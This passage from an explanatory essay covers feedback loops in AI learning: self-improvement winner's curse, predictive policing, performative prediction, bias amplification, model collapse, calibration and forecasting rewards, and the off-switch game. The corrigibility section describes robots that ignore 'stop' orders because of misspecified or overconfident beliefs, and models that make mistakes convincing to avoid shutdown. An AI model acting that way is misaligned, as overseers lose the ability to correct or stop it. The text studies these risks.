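Much of the harm from such experiments may fall on other people, however. If the bank's pessimistic prediction is right, 15 of the 100 borrowers in its trial will default, and some may end up worse off than if the bank had turned them away. A program that plays Go can try a strange move with almost no risk of harm, but an adviser should not tell one client in twenty, at random, to invest her redundancy payment in a restaurant. For decisions like hers, developers have to rely on less direct evidence from simulations, records of what other people chose, or experiments in which the worst result is tolerable.

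### When a lucky result looks like progress

An overrated option also goes uncorrected if the learner stops measuring it properly. A system that tries to improve itself might test several changes and adopt the one with the largest measured gain. That measurement is likely to be too high, because changes that were lucky in the test are more likely to come first, an effect known as the winner's curse.

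*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a case in which every available change is slightly harmful. Suppose, for example, that each of ten changes lowers a model's accuracy by one percentage point, and that the test measures each change with an independent random error whose standard deviation is two points. Each change then has a 31% chance of looking like an improvement, and there is a more than 97% chance that at least one of them will. If the system adopted one apparent improvement per round whenever it found one, then over 20 rounds it would report progress nearly every time while losing almost 20 points of accuracy.

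A larger test helps. With about 16 times as many questions, the standard deviation would fall to half a point, and the system would adopt a harmful change in about 21% of rounds. But testing more candidates in each round makes the problem worse, because at least one is more likely to score well by chance.

These calculations assume new test questions in every round, but developers commonly reuse the same ones. When they do, luck may have inflated the current version's score, which later candidates have to beat. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, this may make the system more cautious, but may also lead it to keep a version chosen partly by chance.

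Developers can detect the decline with questions they don't use to choose between versions. It also helps to compare each version with a much older one. Cursor tests each Composer update, for example, but the test could miss a small loss, and with several updates a day these losses could add up.

### Sending police where police have already been

Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Some of these records come from residents' reports, and others come from incidents that officers discover on patrol. Ensign's team built a simple model of what happens when a program learns from what its own patrols discover. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B.

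An urn of coloured balls represents the program's beliefs about crime, with red for area A and black for area B. Each morning the program draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the program adds another ball of that colour. If not, the urn stays the same.

Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. After the first discovery, two of the three balls have the same colour, so two thirds of patrols go to that area. More patrols there lead to more discoveries, which add more balls of that colour. The proportions eventually settle at a random value, and with this starting point every split is equally likely. If the program ends up sending 80% of patrols to A, it will find about 80% of the recorded crime there, and its records will appear to justify the patrols.

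A small real difference in crime between A and B makes the problem worse. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If patrols were proportional to crime, as the researchers want, about 48% would go to A and 52% to B. Instead, the program ends up sending all of them to B.

To see why, suppose 60% of the balls are black. In 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 in B and discovers 66 crimes, and about 400 in A and discovers 40. Black balls therefore make up 62% of the new balls, which raises their share of the urn slightly. The same thing happens on average at any other mixture, so the share keeps rising towards 100%.

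Residents' reports reduce the problem because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives A about 46% of patrols instead of the correct 48%. The error grows when the areas differ more or the program relies more on discoveries.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. After the officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other colour. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A, and the true crime rate is 10% in both areas. In 1,000 days the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program keeps a tenth of those from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each, in line with the equal crime rates.

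This works well but wastes most of the data. Another method keeps every discovery but gives it less weight the more often officers patrol the area. Neither method can help if officers have stopped patrolling an area altogether, so both still require some exploration.

The researchers tested the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had seven. Estimates of actual drug use for the two areas were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Dividing patrols in proportion to those estimates would have put 61% of officers in the first area, but the uncorrected urn model assigned all of them there. The corrected model came close to 61%.

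They also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated years for each comparison. Its predictions varied widely and didn't settle on the right split. When the researchers filtered its input in the same way, the predictions still varied, but around the right split.

The correction depends on officers discovering crime in proportion to how often it happens. If they record an offence in one area that they would ignore in another, filtering by patrol frequency does not remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, so their solution may fail.

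### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect what the police record but not how much crime there is, whereas Hogarth's physician changed the outcome itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

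Some performative predictions undermine themselves instead. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, so many drivers may avoid the road that the jam never forms. Similarly, police sent to a predicted crime hotspot may deter the crimes.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Suppose that 5% of a bank's borrowers would default if it predicted that none would, and that each percentage point it adds to its prediction raises the true default rate by half a point. The bank predicts 6%, and 8% default. It retrains and predicts 8%, and 9% default. Eventually it predicts 10%, and 10% do default.

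The model is now performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the results of its own predictions would leave it unchanged. The bank cannot tell from the model's accuracy that anything is wrong, even though half of the defaults would not have happened if the model had predicted no risk.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people react mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never settle. For example, if each percentage point the bank added to its predicted default rate raised the actual rate by 1.2 points, every round of retraining would push the prediction higher until nearly everyone defaulted or the bank stopped lending.

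A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available. In another of the paper's examples, the prediction influences how a biased coin lands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, plus a tenth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is about 72.2%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. But a prediction of 75% has a smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the slight inaccuracy adds.

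A system rewarded for predicting people accurately may therefore have an incentive to make them more predictable, much as the system that served Bob could increase its reward by changing what he wanted. Neither kind of accuracy measures whether the outcome is good for people, which is what matters.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model settle on the one with the greatest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, still describes repeated retraining as the foundational way to reach stability. It also covers variants that prevent large jumps between versions of the model or protect underrepresented groups. Developers can't tell from any of this whether people would want the stable outcome.

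### How a small human bias grows

People and AI systems learn from each other. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested how a bias passes between them. The researchers showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

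The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new arrays as more sad, a bias about five times as large as that of the people who gave the answers.

A classifier can amplify a bias in its training data because doing so improves its score. Suppose the images contain no useful information and 53% of the labels are "sad". A classifier that always says "sad" will match 53% of the labels, whereas one that says it at random 53% of the time will match only about 50%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random labels with this slight imbalance, it called every image sad. When they used accurate labels and switched 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3%. Besides slowing learning, noisy feedback can therefore cause a system to exaggerate whatever bias the feedback contains.

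New participants then judged 300 arrays. For each, they gave their own answer, saw another answer, and decided whether to change theirs. The four groups of 50 differed in where the other answers came from and what the researchers told participants about the source. In the human-only version, people trained on the original participants' answers replaced the classifier. The table shows how often participants' first answers were "more sad".

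| Real source of the other answers | What participants believed | First block of trials | Last block of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Other people | No reliable change over time | No reliable change over time |

Participants gave these answers before they saw the AI's answer to the same array, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copied its answer. They also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI, while people who knew they were dealing with other people did so in 11%. Both the AI's more consistent bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI seem to have contributed.

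In another task, an accurate AI had the opposite effect. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about two points. Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, although its effect was as large as that of the accurate one.

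A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these images and 38% of the time afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead of the images showed no such increase.

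The main experiment tracked how bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people. It did not train another AI on the newly biased judgements, so it covers only one turn of the loop. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts. In the face task, people who worked without help overcame their initial bias after the first block, which suggests that experience with the task can counteract it. But many beliefs about politics or other people are much harder to check than the expression on a face.

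### Can a whole population become stuck?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if the loop continues for many turns. They define "lock-in" as a state in which certain beliefs or values become dominant and persist while the alternatives dwindle. They hypothesize that people and language models will eventually lead each other into confident false beliefs that are hard to correct.

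The suggested cause is double counting. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a local bridge is unsafe, and the developer trains the next version on her conversation. When that version says the bridge is unsafe, she takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain. Her greater certainty then goes into the training data, although nobody has looked at the bridge again.

In the mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. People repeatedly take measurements with random errors, and combine them with the AI's estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports back. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means treating the other's information as being as reliable as it claims, and a value of 0.1 means discounting its claimed precision by a factor of ten. Beliefs fail to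 converge on the truth if:

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in both directions, multiplying the number of people by both trust values gives exactly 1, and everyone eventually finds the true value. With trust of 0.2, the product is 4. The weight of old opinions then grows about fourfold each time they pass from people to the AI and back. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so random errors in the earliest measurements soon outweigh anything people observe later.

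The theorem shows that the group will never reach exactly the right value, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If many people took careful measurements at the start, the remaining error might be small. A large population doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues remark that a poll of 5 million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

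The formula also applies to a single user. The product of the two levels of trust must then exceed 1, so either the person or the AI has to trust the other more than itself. This might describe an isolated person who relies heavily on an agreeable chatbot. Dohnány et al. argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's maladaptive beliefs in this way, and that in extreme cases this could contribute to psychiatric illness. Their framework is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

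Qiu's team also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. An "authority", played by the same model, read all the opinions and summarised them. The copies consulted it, then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, the copies' opinions started out varied but ended up close together, near one end of the range.

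The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement without evidence, but its setup made agreement easy. The agents were told to trust the authority and received no new facts. Since every participant was the same model, the model's tendencies may explain some of the agreement. The researchers want future simulations to include new evidence, because real lock-in would require people to resist such evidence.

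### What conversations with chatbots show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, especially those related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year covered by the data, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

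The researchers also examined the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend could be due to the new version. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically reliable.

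The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They don't know whether OpenAI trained on these particular conversations, so they assume these conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general. Variety in what people discuss is also an indirect measure of what they believe. For example, someone may ask about fewer moral questions because a new model is better at other work. Both model families in the data are now old, so the results say little about how current systems affect people.

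Other evidence about influence on users is even more indirect. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases associated with chatbots and predictive text, such as "let me check and get back to you", increasingly appear in everyday conversation. But people can pick up a phrase without changing their beliefs, and they were using such phrases long before chatbots. Research on recommendation algorithms, the closest precedent, has produced conflicting findings about echo chambers, and Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

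Fact-checking works against lock-in, and so does the growing use of training sources that don't depend on human opinion, such as programs that test whether code works. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces balance against the feedback loop. The balance probably differs by subject, since using a bridge will eventually expose a false belief about how much weight it can hold, while a belief about how to treat other people may never be tested this way.

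### When models learn from their own output

A feedback loop can also form without changing anyone's beliefs. Model collapse happens when a model performs worse because it was trained on text or images that models generated. Qiu and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues with identifying the problem. As generated material spreads online, developers may accidentally collect it when they gather data for a new model.

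Rare information can disappear when models learn from text that earlier models generated. Suppose one in every 100 texts mentions a rare disease. A model learns this rate accurately and generates 100 texts, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the next model learns that the disease never comes up, and so does every model after it. If some do, the disease can still disappear in a later generation. Rare subjects are much more likely to be lost this way than common ones, so each generation of texts tends to be less varied than the last.

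Keeping the original data in every training set prevents this particular loss. If the second model trains on the original 100 texts as well as the 100 generated ones, the disease still appears in at least one of the 200 texts, and later models can still learn about it. The protection weakens if developers keep adding generated text without giving the originals more weight, because the originals become a smaller share of the total.

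Checking the generated material also makes a great difference. AlphaProof could safely learn from its own proofs because a separate program had tested them. Even with checking, though, a system could keep producing the same few kinds of correct proof.

Old data is less helpful against lock-in among people. It records earlier opinions, including mistaken ones, but nothing that has happened since. Newer human writing covers recent events but may already reflect what chatbots have told people, and a developer can't tell how much from the text alone.

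### Breaking the loop with comparisons

Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring this influence with randomised experiments. An AI company could vary what different users see and follow them over time. Outside researchers could use a browser extension to change a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. If the groups' views then diverged, the researchers would know that the answers had contributed to the difference.

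Developers could apply the same idea to systems that learn from their users' work. Tencent's Echo learns from the code that programmers keep, but programmers may keep a mediocre suggestion simply because it appeared first. If Echo withheld suggestions for a small, random share of requests, its developers would see what programmers write unprompted. Those programmers would have to type a little more, a small burden compared with what Hogarth's physician would have asked of his patients if he had tested his method by touching only half of them.

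## Can a system learn when to doubt itself, ask for help and accept correction?

Hogarth's physician had plenty of feedback but never questioned his method. A wiser doctor might have wondered why his predictions came true so often, or listened to a colleague who told him to wash his hands. Johnson and colleagues class these skills as metacognition, which they consider the weak point in machine wisdom. They expect machines to learn a great deal from experience but doubt that they will learn metacognition from experience alone.

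### Why experience may not be enough

Johnson and colleagues argue that people learn object-level strategies, such as putting family relationships first, by trial and error and from one another. These strategies vary so much between areas of life that nobody could write them all down, so they think machines should learn them from experience too. Metacognition, by contrast, is useful in every area of life, and they suspect that evolution built most of it into the human brain.

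The next premise is that training usually scores a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. Scoring outputs may indirectly favour sound reasoning, but models are so opaque that developers can't easily tell, and "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". Suppose two advisers both tell the woman with the redundancy payment to wait before investing in her brother's restaurant. One has noticed that he hasn't seen the restaurant's accounts, while the other tells every client to wait. Training that scores only the advice would reward both equally. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a system trained this way would often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise itself.

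The first premise, the division between learned strategies and evolved metacognition, is the weaker one. It is offered only as a starting point, and it partly undercuts the conclusion. Evolution also selected for results, since it favoured whoever survived and had children, however they reasoned. If it produced metacognition anyway, selection by results can produce it, given enough trials in sufficiently varied conditions. The premise about training is stronger, but it depends on the training tasks. If some clients lose a good opportunity by waiting, the adviser who always says "wait" will start to earn less than the one who checks the accounts.

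The article proposes two ways to train metacognition more directly. A model could first learn to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as intellectual humility, and then learn to carry it out. Alternatively, it could state both its strategy and its answer, and earn a reward only if both were right. The standard could be what a wise person would do, or whether people find the model's explanation acceptable. Either method would catch the adviser who always says "wait", at least until he learned to give every client the same reason, such as not having seen the accounts. The article also cites evidence that models give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers, so a model may state whichever strategy earns the reward, even if it didn't use it.

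Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that training will never be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". Current language models produce one token at a time and do little explicit planning, so they may need a different architecture. One suggestion is to add checkpoints where a system pauses if its confidence is too low, then tries again or seeks outside verification. That would work only if the system's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. Confidence is also the easiest part of metacognition to measure, so it provides the best test of what feedback can teach.

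### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of behaviour partly to how developers score tests. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is.

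Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower on most of them than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The researchers argue that adding a few tests of honesty won't change this while the main tests still reward guessing.

They would instead add a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A correct answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1, so a model with 70% confidence should answer, for an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9, and the same model should abstain, because answering would lose two points on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2). Stating the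 threshold matters because a doctor should take fewer risks than a pub quiz player, and the question alone doesn't show which penalty applies.

This reasoning shows the best response to a scoring rule, but not how strongly the rule affects a trained model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions, rewarding it only for correct answers. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model was about as accurate as before this training but more overconfident.

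### How to reward honest confidence

To discourage overconfidence, a developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and score that number as well. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model says 70%, its expected loss is:

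0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and is penalized by the squared error of its stated confidence. If that confidence is 100%, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.30. A stated confidence of 50% gives an expected loss of 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss.

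If the Brier score were used alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues therefore give the usual point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier loss. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right then scores p² on average. The 70% answer scores 0.49 and the deliberately wrong one scores zero, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

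The researchers prove that a similar reward works with any proper scoring rule that limits its penalties. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no such limit. If the model received this score plus one point for a correct answer, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the researchers mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the useful paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows the results. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The last column is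 an average over six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Training | Asked to analyse its uncertainty? | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Combined reward | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Combined reward | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

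Telling the model to reflect on its uncertainty helped a little, but changing the reward helped far more. On mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. On HotpotQA, a model that gave every answer 62% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones 69% of the time with the combined reward and 50% of the time with the right-or-wrong reward, which is no better than chance. The model trained with the combined reward had acquired some ability to recognise its mistakes, but not much. It still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

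These results weaken the claim that scoring outputs can't train metacognition, but only for a skill that the model can express as a number and that can be checked against a known answer. It is less clear that such training improves the reasoning behind the number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested a proper score for the reasoning itself on ChaosNLI, a set of language questions on which people disagree, and found that it made no robust difference. The model's probabilities hardly changed with the line of reasoning, so the scores gave little basis for preferring one line over another.

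### Learning from how events turn out

Unlike someone answering trivia questions, a forecaster has to state a confidence before anybody knows the answer. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range forecasters learned little partly because their feedback came too late. A developer can avoid the delay by collecting thousands of questions about past events, hiding the outcomes, and letting a model practise on them. The events must be more recent than the text the model originally learned from, or it may remember the outcomes.

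In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions generated from news articles. The model read only articles published before a cutoff date, made four separate forecasts, and received a reward based on the logarithmic score. They then tested it on 293 later questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the model's forecasts were barely better than that before training. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training.

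In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic reported a similar result in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On a scale where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. Some concerned events after the test questions began, so besides learning to forecast, the model may have learned some of what happened in that period.

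Both companies have a commercial interest in the method, and both tested it on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* questions claims based on such tests, because information about the outcomes often leaks into the material a model reads. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job. It trained agents on real outcomes for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, though eight days is too short to show whether the improvement would last.

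Open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, need an answer as well as a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) therefore trains a model with a reward that combines accuracy with an adapted Brier score, much as Damani's team did. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but *OpenForecaster* reports that it competes with models of over 100 billion on 302 test questions.

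A single event is poor evidence of how good a forecast was. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast's squared error is 0.49, while a worse-informed forecast of 20% has an error of only 0.04. Training will favour the second forecast that time, although the first will do better over many similar events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that training for too long can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and interprets this as a sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

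A rubric could reward careful research even when the forecast turned out to be wrong, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues propose. The feedback would also arrive long before the event. But *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) observes that earlier work on rubrics had not settled which criteria suit forecasting, or which steps in a long investigation should get credit.

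An AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The report describes them as built on general language models, not trained on forecasting questions, so the win isn't evidence that training on outcomes works. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved, attributes their success mainly to speed, since an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's, and that it is sometimes too confident in its reasoning.

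The woman with the redundancy payment also needs a conditional forecast, one that compares how her savings and her relationship with her brother would fare if she invested and if she didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the agenda expected gradual improvement.

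### When is a question worth asking?

A system that knows it is unsure can often ask someone. Right-or-wrong tests discourage this because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, they give no credit for requesting clarification. Ratings of single replies can discourage it too, since a rater comparing a question with a finished answer may see only that the question hasn't helped yet. For example, the chatbot that Meta trained to earn hearts asked fewer follow-up questions.

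*CollabLLM* (2025) tries to solve this by scoring each reply on the conversation it leads to. A simulation continues the conversation from the reply, and a reward function scores the whole exchange by how well it serves the user's goal. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give high-scoring replies. A clarifying question can score highly even though it contains no answer.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Suppose that 70% of people who ask this mean mobiles, and that a useful answer is worth 10 points and a useless one nothing. Answering straight away is worth 7 points on average. Asking "mobile or landline?" first is worth 10 points, minus a deduction for the user's time and patience. The system should ask if the deduction is 1 point, but if it is 4, the system should answer and let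 the user correct it. If 95% of users mean mobiles, an immediate answer is worth 9.5 points on average, so the system should answer straight away even when the deduction for asking is only 1.

A question is useful if its answer could change what the system does next, so a system may be very unsure and still have no reason to ask. If a headache has two possible causes that call for the same treatment, for example, finding out which it is won't change the advice.

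If the reward doesn't penalise questions for the burden they put on the user, training will favour asking whenever there is any doubt, much as Cursor's reward led Composer to ask needless questions. The penalty is hard to set, partly because a simulated user will answer twenty questions without getting annoyed unless the designers make it impatient. The right penalty also depends on the decision. Someone choosing a ringtone won't put up with much questioning, but an adviser should probably ask the woman what losing the money would do to her relationship with her brother, even if she finds the question painful.

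Systems can also learn what to ask a search engine. In *FutureWorld*, search queries count as actions by the agent, so training it on forecast accuracy also affects which queries it chooses. The feedback is coarse, because a good forecast can reinforce a pointless search along with a useful one. Still, information makes a large difference to what a model can learn from training. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic's model gained about seven points when it had research to read and only three when it didn't.

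### When should a system let someone stop it?

Sometimes a person objects before the system asks anything. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines this situation with a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the action. The robot aims to benefit the person but isn't certain that the action would.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let the person switch it off, even though nobody has programmed it to be obedient, because it is uncertain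 whether the action is good and the person can tell.

But people make mistakes. A person who judges wrongly 20% of the time will block some good actions and allow some bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. The table also shows the values for a more confident robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for someone who errs 20% of the time |
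|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

At 95% confidence, the robot does better to act than to wait for the fallible person. With these payoffs, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), where p is the robot's confidence and e is the person's error rate. Waiting is better when p is less than 1 − e, so the robot should defer when its confidence is lower than the rate at which the person is right, which is 80% here.

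When a mistake would do more harm, a system should be more confident before it acts without asking. If a bad action were worth -100 instead of -10, acting at 95% confidence would be worth only 4.5, while waiting for the same fallible person would be worth 6.6. A system that sensibly corrects a spelling mistake without asking should still wait for permission before deleting a customer's records.

The same reasoning helps separate accepting correction from sycophancy. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a date, and a user who is right about such things 80% of the time says the date is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 83%. Perhaps it should look the date up, but it shouldn't simply give in. If it had started at 60%, its confidence should have fallen to about 27%, and it should have changed its answer.

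### What if the system's beliefs are wrong?

Every number in the off-switch game comes from the robot's own beliefs. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the robot may lose its reason to obey if its designers specify those beliefs wrongly. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.) For example, the designers of a cleaning robot might list every preference an owner could have about tidiness but forget that papers on the floor may be valuable. When the owner shouts "stop", no preference on the list explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and keeps cleaning.

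Overconfidence can have the same effect even when no possibilities are missing. A robot that starts out 95% sure of a good result will still be about 83% sure after the fallible person tells it to stop. It calculates that carrying on is worth about 6.5 and stopping is worth nothing, so it carries on. If the true chance of a good result before the objection was only 60%, the robot should have stopped. A system learns less from people's corrections the more it overestimates its own knowledge.

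Better calibration would help, but calibration tends to be worst in unfamiliar situations. Even with the combined reward, the model that Damani's team trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21 on new kinds of questions. A system overconfident by that much would be right 74% of the time when it claimed to be 95% sure. In the off-switch game, it would choose to act, even though acting would actually be worth 4.8 and waiting would be worth 5.4.

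One reply to Carey is to give the system broader beliefs. If it allows some probability for goals that its designers did not list, an unexpected "stop" can count as evidence for one of them. This helps with goals the designers forgot, but they still have to decide how much probability to set aside. The system will dismiss the order if they set aside too little, and will keep interrupting people who want it to continue if they set aside too much.

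Carey preferred to rely on weaker assumptions. A small part of the system, which engineers could check separately, might enforce shutdown commands even if the rest of the system had the wrong beliefs. However, the system would also obey mistaken commands. In the example with equal gains and losses, a robot whose 95% confidence was fully justified would lose 1.5 points on average by deferring to the fallible person. That loss may be acceptable when the developer can't tell whether the confidence is justified, especially if some mistakes can't be undone. Carey acknowledged that such a guarantee is hard to combine with a system that also learns what people value.

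But a separate module doesn't improve the person's judgement, which the game treats as fixed. A system that learned to make its mistakes convincing, as the models in the experiments by Wen's team did, could avoid being switched off without interfering with its off switch, because people would seldom see a reason to use it.

### Testing wise reasoning

Calibration tests and the off-switch game both assume that an answer or action is definitely good or bad. To study wisdom more broadly, psychologists give people a social dilemma, or a choice between things they can't measure on one scale, and ask them to reflect on what should happen next. Raters then score the reflections against fixed criteria. Possible criteria from the Wise Reasoning Model, one of the theories that Johnson and colleagues compare in a preprint, are intellectual humility, seeking out and integrating other people's viewpoints,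 and recognising that circumstances are uncertain and may change. Raters can judge these without knowing how things turn out.

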